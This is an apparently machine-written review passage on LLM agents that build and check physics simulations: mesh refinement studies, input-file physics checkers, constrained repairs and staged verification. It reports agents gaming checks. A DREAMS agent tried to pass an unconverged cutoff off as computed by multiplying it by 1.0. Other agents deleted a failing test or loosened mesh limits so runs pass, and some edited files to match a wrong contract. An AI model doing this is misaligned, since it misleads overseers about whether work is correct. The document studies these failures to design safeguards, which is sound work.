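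A loose solver tolerance can make the mesh study understate the error. Suppose the solver stops early on the two finer mirror meshes and returns 1.10 and 1.08 instead of 1.12 and 1.06. The differences between meshes become 0.20 and 0.02, and the observed order rises to 3.3. The index drops to 0.26%, even though the fine-mesh result is now nearly 5% too high (author's calculation). The only visible warning is the observed order, which is well above the 2 that a typical flow solver can achieve.

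The journal therefore recommends that the error from stopping the iterations be at least ten times smaller than the discretisation error. On the fine mirror mesh, that means stopping when the drag is within about 0.003 of its final value. The journal also asks for residuals to fall by a factor of at least 1,000, preferably 10,000, but warns that even this doesn't guarantee adequate convergence.

### How well language models choose these settings

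*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can pick a setting that is accurate enough without wasting computing time. The main tests use 11 simulators of fluids, solids and plasmas. In each task, the model chooses one setting, such as the cell size, the time step or a convergence tolerance, while the others stay at reasonable values. The model succeeds if the simulator's output is close enough to a reference solution. The researchers measure computation by counting the arithmetic operations in each run, so the measurement doesn't depend on the computer.

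The baseline for the models was a plain scan, in which ordinary code tries about 20 settings one after another. The model had a single guess in 2,643 tasks. In 2,304 it had up to ten attempts and received feedback after each, including how much the result differed from one at a finer resolution.

| | One guess | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, by model | 45–62% | 66–81% |
| Average at low accuracy | 64% | 73% |
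| Average at high accuracy | 39% | 71% |
| Computing cost of successful tasks | 2–6 times the cheapest adequate setting | typically 1.5–2.7 times the scan |

With repeated attempts, the models usually found an adequate setting, but a scan would have found one at lower cost. Some models tried to save money by skipping intermediate resolutions and accepted results that had not converged. Others started with an unnecessarily fine mesh and then made tiny adjustments. Using a model to choose the starting point for a search algorithm improved the success rate slightly but doubled the cost, again because the model started with too fine a mesh.

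Worked examples raised the success of single guesses by as much as 29%, but made repeated attempts less successful because the model stayed close to the settings it had seen. An agent that copies a tutorial's mesh may likewise stay too close to it on later attempts.

The five models, of which GPT-5 was the best, are now well behind the leading ones, and newer models may guess better. The tasks were also easier than real ones because the model had to choose only one setting. With three settings to choose and 20 values for each, a full scan would take 8,000 runs, and a good guess would help much more. For a single setting, though, Cao and colleagues recommend that the model call a scanning program instead of choosing a value by reasoning. *Reliability by Architecture* cites their result to support giving such work to fixed code.

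### Rejecting untested values in DREAMS

*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that requires a convergence study before it accepts a result. Its agents use density functional theory, which predicts the properties of materials from the behaviour of their electrons. The solver builds the electrons' wave patterns from simple waves, and a setting called the cutoff determines how short those waves can be. Raising the cutoff captures finer detail but requires more computation, as smaller cells do in a flow simulation.

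Experts first list the sensitive parameters, such as the cutoff. Each time an agent sets up a calculation, it must state the purpose and justify every value. In exploratory work, it may fix a sensitive parameter at a reasonable guess. In production work, which supports a reported result, the value must come from an earlier convergence study, unless the calculation is itself varying that parameter. Without such a study, the parameter fails review even if its value is plausible. Fixed code checks that the cited source exists and contains the same number, and a second language model judges whether the source is appropriate.

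In one test, the agents had to compare how strongly carbon monoxide binds to two kinds of site on a platinum surface. They tried cutoffs from 40 to 80 rydbergs, a unit of energy. The computed energy was still changing at 80, so the selection code returned no value. An agent then tried to register 80 by passing it through the arithmetic tool, first unchanged and then multiplied by 1.0, which would have made it look like a computed result. The reviewing model rejected both attempts. A wider study later gave a cutoff of 95 rydbergs, and the agents repeated the tests that had used 80.

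Under the rule, agents may also have to run a test that changes little. The agents had left 12 ångströms of empty space above the surface without testing that distance, so the final report failed. The extra study showed that 12 ångströms was adequate and that 10 would have taken less computation.

Without these safeguards, the same agents carried out only 81% of the essential steps correctly, yet came within 0.2% of a human expert's answer. Their tests of the slab's thickness and the empty space had not converged, but the errors partly cancelled in the final subtraction. A reviewer who checked only the final number against the expert's would have approved the work, even though the errors might not cancel on another surface. With the safeguards, the agents completed all 26 essential steps correctly and came within 0.1%, but used about 13 times as many input tokens.

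The system can still miss an untested setting if the experts leave it off the list. The reviewing model also missed five defects and raised two false alarms in 145 constructed scenarios. The selection code compares each value with the most refined one tested, not with an extrapolated limit. For the mirror, with a tolerance of 6%, that method would accept the middle mesh, whose result is 9% too high.

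### A mesh test that a coarse mesh can pass

*AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans and runs flow studies and drafts papers about them. Before it uses a mesh, the agent makes a second one, refined by about 10% near walls and 5% elsewhere. It runs both with the same physics and compares quantities such as drag and wall friction. If any of these quantities changes by more than 5%, the agent must follow up with extrapolation or the grid convergence index.

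The test is weak when the refinement is small. The NPARC Alliance warns that the raw difference between two meshes is a poor measure of the error, because a refinement ratio close to 1 makes the difference artificially small. If the mirror follows the same power law as before, making every cell on the coarse mesh 10% smaller changes the drag by only about 3%. The agent would never reach the more careful calculation, because the coarse mesh would pass with a drag 26% too high (author's calculation).

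The system's main discovery was a correction to a turbulence model that reduced the error in wall friction, measured against reference data, by 7.89%. In the mesh test, the friction changed by less than 2%. For a second-order method and cells 10% smaller, a 2% change corresponds to a remaining error of nearly 10% (author's calculation). Some of that error would affect the original and corrected models equally, so the improvement may well be real, but the test is too weak to confirm it. Somasekharan and colleagues also ran two general research agents for comparison, which reported rankings and trends without any mesh test.

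The researchers also tested another part of the system, in which a model that can read images inspects plots of the results. They damaged each of four accepted cases in four ways, making 16 faulty ones. The model caught all 12 with missing outputs, wrong magnitudes or broken post-processing, but only two of the four runs that stopped before the flow settled. The researchers had changed the planned end time in those four runs to match the early stop, so the plots could look complete.

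The experiment didn't include an under-refined mesh, so we can't tell from it how well the mesh test works. A picture is unlikely to help detect one, since the flow on a coarse mesh can look smooth and plausible.

### Running the refinement study

The person who will use the result should set the tolerance on the quantity of interest before any run starts. The margin in the decision is a good guide to how tight it should be. If the mirror's drag coefficient can be at most 1.10 and a preliminary estimate is 1.06, an uncertainty of 2% is small enough, but 10% is not. *CFD Forge* did not accept a solution after refining the mesh because there was no tolerance to test it against. Setting the tolerance early also prevents an agent from loosening it to fit the result.

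The agent can then do the repetitive work of building at least three meshes by the same recipe, with a refinement ratio of 1.3 or more. It keeps the physics unchanged and tightens the solver tolerance until the iteration error is negligible. If the flow changes with time, it refines the time step in the same way. If a mesh fails, the agent can repair it but must then rebuild the others in the same way.

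Ordinary code should read the quantity of interest from the saved output and compute the observed order of convergence, the extrapolated value and the grid convergence index. It should withhold the index if the differences between successive refinements change sign or fail to shrink, or if the observed order is far from the theoretical one. The agent can investigate the cause, but it should not be able to replace the missing index with its own judgement that the mesh is adequate.

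If the index is valid but too large, the code can also calculate the next mesh. Reducing the mirror's index from 3.5% to 2% requires cells smaller by a factor of (3.5/2)^(1/1.58), or about 1.4, and so roughly three times as many cells in three dimensions. If that requires too much computation, the user has to decide whether to run it anyway or accept a wider error band.

In a design study with dozens of similar shapes, the agent can run the three-mesh test on the most demanding shape and only the middle mesh on the rest, applying the middle mesh's error band to those results. For the mirror, that band is about 11%, three times as wide as the fine mesh's, so it is suitable for a first ranking of shapes but not for a decision that depends on a 2% difference. If a change in speed or geometry creates thinner layers or new eddies, the agent needs to repeat the three-mesh test because the old error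 estimate no longer applies.

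## Checking the input file and repairing failed runs

A mesh study can't find an error in the equations, because every mesh in the study approximates the same wrong problem. The input file defines that problem before the solver starts, so ordinary code can read the file, work out which equations and conditions it encodes, and compare them with the request. The comparison matters again when an agent edits the file to repair a failed run, because the edit can also change the problem.

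### Reading the equation from the file

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that rebuilds the equation being solved from the input file for MOOSE, the solver behind AutoMOOSE. The file is a list of objects, and each object that describes physics adds a known term to the equation, so the program doesn't need to run the solver or consult a language model.

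Suppose a wall of thickness L contains heating wires that release heat at a uniform rate q. With k for the thermal conductivity and T for the temperature, the steady temperature across the wall satisfies −(kT′)′ = q. The finite-element method multiplies this equation by a smooth "test function" ψ and integrates across the wall. Integration by parts then gives

∫ kT′ψ′ dx − ∫ qψ dx − [kT′ψ] = 0

where the square brackets mean the value at the right face minus the value at the left. Each piece corresponds to an object in the file:

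| Object in the file | What it adds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| HeatConduction | ∫ kT′ψ′ dx | heat spreads through the wall |
| HeatSource | −∫ qψ dx | the wires release heat |
| NeumannBC on a face | −hψ at that face | heat enters through the face at rate h |
| DirichletBC on a face | T = a given value | the face stays at that temperature |
| nothing on a face | zero | no heat crosses the face |

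The last row shows a common source of hidden errors. If the request sets both faces to 20 °C and the agent omits the line for the right face, MOOSE still runs and treats that face as insulated. The maximum temperature rise is then qL²/(2k) instead of qL²/(8k), four times the correct value (author's example). Similarly, leaving out the lines that stop the beam's ends from rotating turns its clamps into simple supports.

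The program looks up each object in a table of 130 kinds of equation term and 16 kinds of boundary condition. It then writes what Song and colleagues call a physics contract, which lists the terms with their coefficients, the boundary and initial conditions, whether the problem changes with time, and the region and period simulated. The program compares this item by item with a second contract that describes the intended problem.

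- **Satisfied**: the items agree, with numbers matching to one part in a million.
- **Violated**: the items differ, or one contract has an item that the other lacks.
- **Unresolved**: the program can't tell, for example because a coefficient comes from a data table or an object isn't in the lookup table.

A file passes only if it satisfies every check and the program can read everything that affects the equations. An object the program doesn't recognize therefore prevents approval but doesn't count as an error.

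Two different files can encode the same problem, so the program simplifies both contracts before comparing them. For example, it combines two conduction terms that each carry half the conductivity, and it drops a zero-heat-flow condition on a face because leaving the face blank means the same thing.

### How often a working file is wrong

Song and colleagues used the program to test language models on MooseBench, their set of 220 simulation requests covering heat conduction, elastic and plastic materials, flow through porous rock, and changes in a material's internal structure. The requests describe the physics in an engineer's terms and never name a MOOSE object. The researchers prepared a reference input file for each request, and the program derived the intended contract from that file.

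Each model wrote one file per request. In the rows marked "contract first", the model wrote its own physics contract from the request and then used it to write the file.

| Model | Files that ran, of 220 | Encoded a different problem | Satisfied every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-5.4, contract first | 132 | 75 (57%) | 39 |
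| GPT-5.4 mini, contract first | 78 | 52 (67%) | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna, contract first | 110 | 73 (66%) | 29 |
| GPT-6 Sol, contract first | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, contract first | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The other files that ran had only unresolved checks. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-6 Sol produced the second-highest number of files that ran and the highest share of wrong ones. GPT-6.1 Terra's share of wrong files was less than half as large.

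A file counted as having run if MOOSE started solving before any error, or showed no error within two seconds. This is a loose standard, but requiring the run to finish hardly changes the result. For the three models that worked from the request alone, 39 to 56% of the files that ran to completion still described a different problem from the one requested.

These rates are for unaided first drafts. The models had no documentation or tools, and the OpenAI models ran with their reasoning switched off, so a well-equipped agent would probably make fewer mistakes. In *MOOSEnger*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 200 MOOSE prompts. The model produced a running file for 5% of them on its own and for 89.5% with documentation, file checks and MOOSE's error messages. But they counted a prompt as passed if MOOSE exited normally, so the 89.5% may include many files that describe the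 wrong problem.

Of the MooseBench files written from the request alone, 180 were wrong. The most common mistakes were wrong coefficients, in 104 files, and wrong boundary conditions, in 83, and some files had both. Only seven files were wrong solely in the size of the region or the period simulated.

To find out whether the mistakes affected the answers, Song and colleagues solved the files for 98 of the requests and compared the computed fields with the reference solutions. The error exceeded 1% in 56 of the 63 comparable files with a violation and in six of the 48 that satisfied every check. The median error among the files with a violation was 193%. For comparison, a field of zeros has an error of 100%, and the correct field with its sign reversed has an error of 200%.

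Two of the files that violated a check still gave the correct solution. One described an elastic bar by an equivalent diffusion equation, which the program did not recognise as the same problem. Of the six files that passed every check but gave a different answer, two differed from the reference by about 100% because of the mesh. A chemical reaction took place in a layer about 0.3 mm thick, but the cells were 1 to 5 mm wide in both the model's file and the reference. Neither solution was reliable, so even a file with the correct equation needs a mesh study.

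### Testing the checker

The researchers tested the checking program by altering the 220 reference files. They made 962 changes that kept the physics the same, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two, and the program's result never changed. A simpler program that compared objects and values directly would have raised 742 false alarms.

They also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The program approved none of them. It flagged 1,286 as violations and left nine unresolved, and in the other 18 the deletion left no equation to read. These were single, deliberate changes, so the results are weak evidence of how the program handles a file with several unusual features at once.

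The program uses the same lookup table to read the reference files and the models' files, so a mistake in the table could affect both readings and go unnoticed. To guard against this, the researchers ran a sample of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 files with unchanged physics gave the same solution as before, and 75 of 80 comparable files with changed physics gave a different one.

The comparison is also literal, so a model that uses different units or a mirror image of the geometry fails even if its answer would be equivalent. The program doesn't check the coordinate system, which matters when a flat drawing represents a round object such as a pipe. And the program can only be as accurate as its reference files. During the study, the researchers found 38 reaction terms with the wrong sign in 34 of their own reference files. In MOOSE, a positive coefficient means that a reaction consumes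 the substance.

The method can be applied to another solver only if that solver's input format spells out the equation. Song and colleagues consider FEniCS, FreeFEM and FiPy suitable because scripts for these solvers state the equation term by term. OpenFOAM files do not, so OpenFOAM would need a different approach.

### Correcting a file against a misread request

A new job has no reference file, so the intended contract has to come from the request. If the agent writes the contract, it can make the same mistake in both the contract and the input file, and the two will agree. It can also misread the request when writing the contract but still get the input file right.

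Suppose the user confirms that the beam's ends rest on simple supports. The agent writes simple supports into the input file but clamps into the contract. The program detects the mismatch and lists clamps as "expected" and simple supports as "found", so the agent changes the file to clamps. The next check passes, and the computed sag drops from 7.9 to 1.6 mm.

Song and colleagues observed this pattern when they gave models one chance to repair their files. In one group of repairs, the model used the program's report. In another, it received the same contract and request but had to look for errors itself. The researchers scored each repaired file against the expert reference by the weighted share of checks it satisfied.

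When models wrote the contracts, the report did worse than the self-check for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, but better for GPT-6 Sol and the much weaker Qwen3-32B. For the other two models, the difference was too small to be clear. GPT-5.4 mini's revised file scored lower than its original in 35 cases. In 28 of these, the model had introduced a real violation by removing a reported one. The self-check rarely led to this.

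Running the repaired files would not have exposed the damage. For GPT-5.4, the report made the physics worse on average, yet 143 files ran after repair with the report, compared with 138 after the self-check.

The researchers then corrected the contracts in steps and repeated the repairs from the same starting files. GPT-5.4's original files scored 81.1%.

| Contract errors corrected | Score after self-check | Score after the program's report |
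|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 77.8% |
| One third | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Two thirds | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| All that could be corrected | 82.6% | 86.4% |

A better contract hardly helped the self-check, but it made the report much more useful. The other two models tested this way showed the same trend. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate contracts of the seven models, but its files still got worse, so a few wrong entries can damage a file even when the contracts are accurate on average.

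A person should therefore confirm the contract's main physical entries before an agent uses them to guide repairs. The list of Stated, Derived, Assumed and Missing values from the Bangkok tunnel study could serve as this contract if it also covers the equations and boundary conditions. When the file and the contract disagree, the agent should reread the request before deciding which to change.

### Letting fixed code calculate the starting state

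Agents leave fewer errors for a checker to find when they write only part of the input file. *Reliability by Architecture* describes a Stanford University system that divides the writing between a language model and fixed code. The system prepares simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage for GEOS, an open-source simulator of fluids and deforming rock. A GEOS input file can contain about 275 types of element with nearly 3,000 attributes, and these change between releases, so a model can easily write an obsolete element or attribute.

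The Stanford researchers tested the system on two problems. In one, a plume of carbon dioxide rises through a layered aquifer. In the other, one well injects carbon dioxide and another draws fluid out, both at controlled pressures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made ten attempts at each problem with each of four versions of the system. The researchers accepted a simulation only if it finished, passed the physics checks and matched the request.

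| Version | Files with valid structure | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| With documentation, worked examples and instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| With code that also corrects the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| With code that also calculates initial states and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 |

With documentation, the model could write a valid file but still got the numbers in it wrong. The requests specified a pressure that increases with depth under the weight of the brine, which depends on the density in the simulator's fluid model. With the third version, all ten plume files had the wrong starting state. Nine of the ten two-well files broke the required relation between the pressure in the wells and the pressure in the rock, and the run from the tenth stopped at a pressure limit before the solver started.

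A plausible guess is not accurate enough here. If brine has a density of 1,050 kilograms per cubic metre, the pressure 2,000 metres below the surface is

101,325 + 1,050 × 9.81 × 2,000 ≈ 20.7 million pascals

A well that draws fluid out must have a lower pressure than the surrounding rock. If an agent rounds the well pressure up to 21 million pascals and the rock pressure is slightly lower, fluid flows from the well into the rock instead (author's example). Fixed code avoids this error by calculating the rock pressure first and setting the well pressure relative to it.

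The final version needed the structural corrections, even though they look useless in the table. When the researchers reran 20 saved files with calculated starting states, they accepted nine without the corrections and all 20 with them. Most of the failures were two-well files missing a pressure measurement that the calculated well controls relied on.

The researchers had developed the code on these two problems, so the 20 successes don't predict how it would do on a new one. They also used OpenFOAM to simulate a collapsing column of water. When the model had no worked example to copy, adding fixed code raised the pass rate from 10% to 50% for smooth flow and 60% for turbulent flow. The benefit was clearer in a heat-transfer problem with five connected regions, which needs 56 consistent input files. Even with a complete working example, the model wrote only about 43 of them, and none of five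 attempts ran. Once code supplied the missing files, all five ran and passed.

The system also keeps an assumption log. When fixed code fills in a missing value, it records the component, field, value and reason. The system can apply these defaults without asking the user to approve them. The log omits every value the language model wrote, including the guesses that most need review, because the finished file doesn't show which numbers came from the request and which the model guessed. The log could cover those guesses if the model attached origin labels, like those in the tunnel study, as it wrote each value.

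### An injection that never stopped

During development, the Stanford researchers gave the system a request to inject carbon dioxide at 2 kilograms per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the reservoir until day 3,650. The requested total is

2 × 1,460 × 86,400 = 252,288,000 kg

The language model instead wrote files that set the injection rate at 5 or 10 kilograms per second and did not stop injection at day 1,460. The simulations ran and passed the mass-conservation check. The table shows the masses if injection continued to the end (author's calculation).

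| | As requested | 5 kg/s, no stop | 10 kg/s, no stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected by day 1,460 | 252 million kg | 631 million kg | 1,261 million kg |
| Injected by day 3,650 | 252 million kg | 1,577 million kg | 3,154 million kg |
| Stored minus injected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check passes in every column because of what it compares. In a closed reservoir, the mass M of carbon dioxide should satisfy

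M(t) − M(0) = ∫ r_file dt

where r_file is the injection rate in the input file. Doubling that rate doubles both sides, so the difference stays at zero. The requested rate doesn't appear in the equation, and no tolerance, however tight, can make the check respond to it. The check is still useful for finding a solver that loses or creates mass.

The researchers added two checks that the simulation matches the request, using the requested rate instead of r_file. Before the run, code compares the rate, its units, the injected substance, and the start and stop times with the request. The second check, after the run, requires the stored mass to have risen by 252,288,000 kilograms, to within 1%, when injection stops, and then to stay within 1% of the requested total throughout the monitoring period.

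The simulation also has to end a time step exactly when injection stops, because a step that spans the stop could inject for too long. When fixed code wrote the schedule, all five new runs passed, and the stored mass at the stop was within about 160 kilograms of the requested total. These runs show that the researchers corrected this particular error, which they already knew about.

Checking the results alone would not catch every error of this kind. The researchers planted seven errors in a valid file, switched off the input checks and ran the solver. Five errors stopped the run or failed a physics check. Another gave the rock a negative density, which the results check missed because it tested the density of the fluid. The last gave the sealing layer above the reservoir the same permeability as the reservoir, so it no longer acted as a seal. This made no detectable difference to the results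 over the simulated period, but it could matter a great deal over a longer one.

A useful input check has to compare each layer separately. One of the system's permeability checks passes if any value in the file is within a factor of 12 of a requested one. This catches unit-conversion errors, but not a correct value assigned to the wrong layer.

### Using a language model as the checker

Fixed code can check only the requirements that someone has programmed, so the Stanford researchers tried a second language model as a critic. They gave it 12 valid input files and 12 copies that each contradicted one requirement in the request. The critic found all 12 contradictions, none of which the fixed checks had caught.

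The critic was far less useful on the valid files, approving only one and sending the other 11 to a person. When it proposed corrections to the faulty files, seven of the 12 passed the input checks, but one of those seven also changed an unrelated output setting. The critic fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance, so they left it out of their main tests.

The language model that judged files in Li and colleagues' study was much more lenient. It approved all ten input files as matching their requests, although two did not run. In one of these, the agent had included a required constraint on the solution's average value but set it up incorrectly. The leniency was partly by design, because the model was instructed to assess whether the file represented the requested problem. Such verdicts depend heavily on the instructions, so anyone who uses a model this way should first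 test it on both correct and faulty files. Even then, the model is better suited to flagging possible errors for a person than to editing the file.

### Repairs that remove the problem

While developing the system, the Stanford researchers also had a language model rewrite a whole input file to remove warnings about scheduled events. The rewrite removed the warnings, but it also deleted the event that started the solver, so GEOS exited without computing any time steps.

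*VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in scripts for the commercial solver Abaqus. In 45% of the classified failures, the script defined the model but never submitted the job or waited for it to finish. The system now checks each script for these commands before running it. A simple test of the output, such as whether the simulation reached the requested end time, would catch both failures.

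An agent can also make a failure disappear by removing the test. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a study of agents that fix software tests, reports a scenario that kept failing until the test case was deleted on the seventh retry. In simulation, an agent can get the same result by loosening a limit. *IteraSim RAG* (2026), a paper on an agent for OpenFOAM, lists relaxing the limit on badly angled cells among the agent's repairs for a mesh that fails inspection, so the mesh can pass without improving.

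### Keeping repairs small

To prevent such losses, the Stanford system limits how the language model can repair an existing file. The model must name the one attribute or element it wants to change, and it can delete an element only if nothing else in the file refers to it. Fixed code makes the edit on a copy and checks the structure, the physical limits and a list of content that must survive. If a check fails, the original stays as it was. The list is necessary because the file may contain no other reference to the event that starts a solver, in which case the deletion rule would not protect it.

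The researchers tested this by breaking valid files in three ways. They damaged references to a well control and to the solver for the rock, and removed a table of flow properties whose values were in the request. Each fault stopped the simulation, and the model corrected each with a single edit, after which the simulations passed. For the damaged solver reference, all 495 comparisons of pressure, stress and displacement matched the original run exactly. The system left undamaged files alone. The researchers had chosen faults that their repair method was designed for, so the test doesn't show how often it would succeed on other faults.

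The system is less strict when the language model also wrote the original file. It still protects required sections and solver types, but it lets the model change any value. An agent could therefore respond to a pressure warning by lowering the injection rate, and the file's structure would still look intact. To protect the physics, the system would have to lock the requested values as well as the objects that contain them.

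Li and colleagues' system can separate the user's fixed requirements from replaceable choices about how to solve the problem. If a numerical method fails, the agent can then try another without reconsidering the material or the load. AutoMOOSE goes further by limiting automatic repair to the time step, the mesh and the length of the simulated period. After a solver failure, it halves the initial time step and tries again.

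But a numerical failure can have a physical cause. In four of *AutoMOOSE*'s 25 benchmark tasks, the system had written placeholder constants instead of the properties of copper. These made the boundaries between crystals move far too easily, and none of the four runs completed. A small enough time step might have let them finish with the wrong material properties still in the input file. The researchers instead traced the failures to the constants and corrected the code that wrote them.

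Edits to numerical settings can also change the answer. In one of the Stanford tests, the researchers raised the initial time step from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds (about 17 minutes to 12 days) and switched off line search, a safeguard that limits each correction the solver makes. The simulation finished and passed every physics check, so the system attempted no repair. Yet the changes in pressure, stress or displacement differed from those in the original run by up to 8.57%, above the researchers' limit of 1%. Because they altered both settings at once, the time step may not account for the whole difference. An agent that makes either change to get a run to finish should compare the result with a run at a smaller step, or report that it has not done so.

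| Proposed repair | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Correct a name, a reference or the syntax | make the edit, one at a time |
| Reduce the time step or refine the mesh | make the edit within set limits and record it |
| Increase the time step, or loosen a tolerance or mesh limit | make the edit only if a further run tests its effect |
| Change a material, load, boundary condition or schedule | restore the confirmed value, but never choose a new one |
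| Delete an object | do so only if neither the file nor the request needs it |
| Drop or replace a requested feature | ask the user |

### Checking again after every edit

An edit can break something that an earlier check approved, so after every edit the agent has to repeat the whole comparison with the request, not just recheck the line that failed. In Li and colleagues' system, each edit creates a new version of the file, which the software freezes before testing. A result from one version can't count as evidence for the next. If the new version fails, the last accepted one remains in place.

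After a repair, Yin and colleagues' EasyFoam discards everything that depended on the faulty step and recomputes it. If an agent corrects the mesh, for example, it can't reuse a drag coefficient computed on the old one. Results from earlier steps stay valid, and reusing them saves time.

For the beam, a complete recheck would compare the length, load, stiffness, cross-section and supports with the confirmed request, even if the only intended edit was to add the missing cross-section. This takes a fraction of a second and would catch the error if an agent had copied an example's clamped supports along with its cross-section.

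### When to stop and ask

Repeated attempts help only if the agent learns something from each failure. In *IteraSim RAG*, repairs to incompatible boundary conditions end within two or three rounds because fixed rules give the agent a target. If the system's documentation doesn't cover the requested type of simulation, the agent keeps searching without finding anything new until it reaches the limit of ten rounds. In a more extreme case from the study of software tests, one group of tests produced 113 failure reports in a row and no test that could run.

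A retry limit should therefore come with a rule for stopping early. Li and colleagues' software looks for repeated error messages, edits that have no effect, and files that alternate between two versions. The Stanford system does not repeat an edit that has already failed to fix the same error in the same place. It allows up to 20 attempts to correct an input or a failed run, but only two if the simulation finished and then failed a check. The lower limit makes sense, because an agent that keeps changing a working simulation until a check passes may fit the file to the check.

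When VFEAgent reaches its limit on repair attempts, it instead writes the script from a fixed template. The template should always produce a script that runs, though the system never needed it in the reported tests. A script produced this way must still be compared with the request, because a template may have no place for an unusual load or support.

Sometimes no permitted edit can work. The version of GEOS that the Stanford researchers used can't combine an internal well with a fault that the simulator creates at the start of the run. An input file that combines them has a valid structure, but the program stops before the first time step. The user can avoid this by building the fault into the mesh beforehand or by replacing the well with a source that adds fluid throughout a small volume of rock. When the researchers wrote a request that ruled out both options, the system detected the conflict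 and referred it to a person before writing the file.

Along with the last error message, the agent should then tell the user which requirements conflict, which edits it has tried, and what each remaining option would change. Here, building the fault into the mesh keeps the well, while replacing the well stops the user from setting its pressure directly. If the user cares about the pressure in the well, only the first option meets the original request.

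## Judging whether a completed run is right

Once a run has finished and its input file matches the request, the agent that built the simulation model, a second agent, fixed code or a person must decide whether the result is acceptable. The choice matters because a language model can write a convincing physical explanation for a wrong result as easily as for a right one.

### A graphene reactor in six stages

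*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents how a researcher built a difficult simulation with two AI assistants, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher had studied electrical engineering but had no training in fluid mechanics or heat transfer and had never used the MOOSE solver.

The simulation modeled a reactor for growing graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Argon, hydrogen and a little methane flow at low pressure through a 60 cm tube that holds a piece of copper foil. The gas enters at 300 kelvin and reaches 1,273 kelvin in the heated middle. Methane deposits carbon on the foil, and hydrogen etches some of it away.

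When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in a single prompt, neither assistant ever produced one that converged. The researcher then built the simulation in stages and set a test for each stage before starting it.

| Stage | What it adds | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | methane, without reactions | the same methane fraction everywhere |
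| 3 | gas flow | speed at the centre twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | effect of heating on the flow | gas speeds up as its density falls |
| 5 | methane carried by expanding gas | mass conserved within 1%, methane still uniform |
| 6 | reactions on the copper | coverage between 0 and 1, methane balanced within 0.3%, stage 5 returns when reactions are off |

The researcher worked through the stages twice with each assistant. The first time, the prompts gave only the reactor's dimensions and settings. The second time, they also included four rules from published research, such as the correct form of the equation for how methane moves along the tube.

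### An inlet speed four times too high

In stage 3, without the published rules, GPT set the gas speed at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second. The correct speed can be calculated from the flow rate of 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute, which is based on the volume the gas would occupy at atmospheric pressure and 0 °C.

1. The pressure in the tube is 800 millitorr instead of 760,000, so the gas fills 950 times the volume.
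2. At 300 kelvin instead of 273, it fills another 1.10 times the volume. The flow is then about 104,900 cubic centimetres per minute, or 1,748 per second.
3. A tube 2.54 cm across has an area of 5.07 square centimetres.
4. Dividing the flow by the area gives 345 centimetres per second, or 3.45 metres per second.

Using the furnace temperature of 1,273 kelvin in the second step gives 14.6 metres per second, so the assistant probably did this (author's inference). The mistake would count the gas's expansion twice, because the simulation already makes the gas expand as it heats.

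The wrong inlet speed went unnoticed for 13 prompts, until the researcher found it in stage 6. The stage 3 test could not detect it, because the speed at the centre is twice the inlet speed whether the inlet speed is 3.45 or 14.6. The later tests also compared one part of the solution with another, and none compared the flow with the 100.5 units in the specification.

The stage 3 test is also correct only for a round tube, where the speed at the centre should be twice the average. The final models were flat two-dimensional sections, where it should be 1.5 times the average (author's observation). A test like this can reject a correct flow unless someone adapts it to the model's geometry.

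A more robust test would compare the number of gas molecules entering per second with the specification. A flow of 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute is 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ moles per second at any temperature, whereas gas entering at 14.6 metres per second and 300 kelvin supplies more than four times as much (author's calculation).

### A wrong equation that looked like chemistry

Both assistants first chose a transport equation that is valid only for a gas of constant density. Along a tube, with diffusion and reactions left out, the correct and incorrect versions are

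correct: d(ρuY)/dx = 0

incorrect: d(uY)/dx = 0

where ρ is the gas density, u its speed and Y the methane fraction. In steady flow, ρu is the same all along the tube, so the correct equation keeps Y constant. The incorrect one gives

u dY/dx = −Y du/dx

As the gas heats up it accelerates, du/dx is positive, and the methane fraction falls even though nothing consumes methane.

Two versions produced drops in the methane fraction that looked like plausible chemistry. In the first, the fraction dropped by less than 1%, but the dip was centred on the copper foil, where a real reaction would use up methane. In the second, an attempt to suppress the dip effectively removed the flow term, and the fraction fell to about 27% of its inlet value.

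Switching off the reactions exposes the error, because any remaining dip must come from the transport equation. After the researcher corrected the equation, the inlet and outlet methane fractions differed by less than 0.01% in this test.

The test should cover the whole tube, because comparing only the two ends could miss the error. The gas leaves at the temperature it entered, so it slows down again as it cools, and the incorrect equation adds back the methane it removed (author's inference).

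### An assistant that defended a 200-fold error

The next errors appeared in stage 6 with Claude, even though the prompt now included the published rules. The fraction θ of the copper that graphene covers should follow

dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch)/Γ

Here J_dep and J_etch are the rates of deposition and etching per unit area, and Γ is the amount of carbon in a complete layer. J_dep contains a factor of (1 − θ), or a power of it, so deposition slows as the free copper runs out.

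Claude's first version left out both this factor and the etching. A later version used a fixed methane concentration instead of the computed one and mixed up units. Another version inverted a formula for the gas density, and the graphene covered 98.5% of the copper in half a second, about 200 times too fast. That run still converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and mass balanced almost to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

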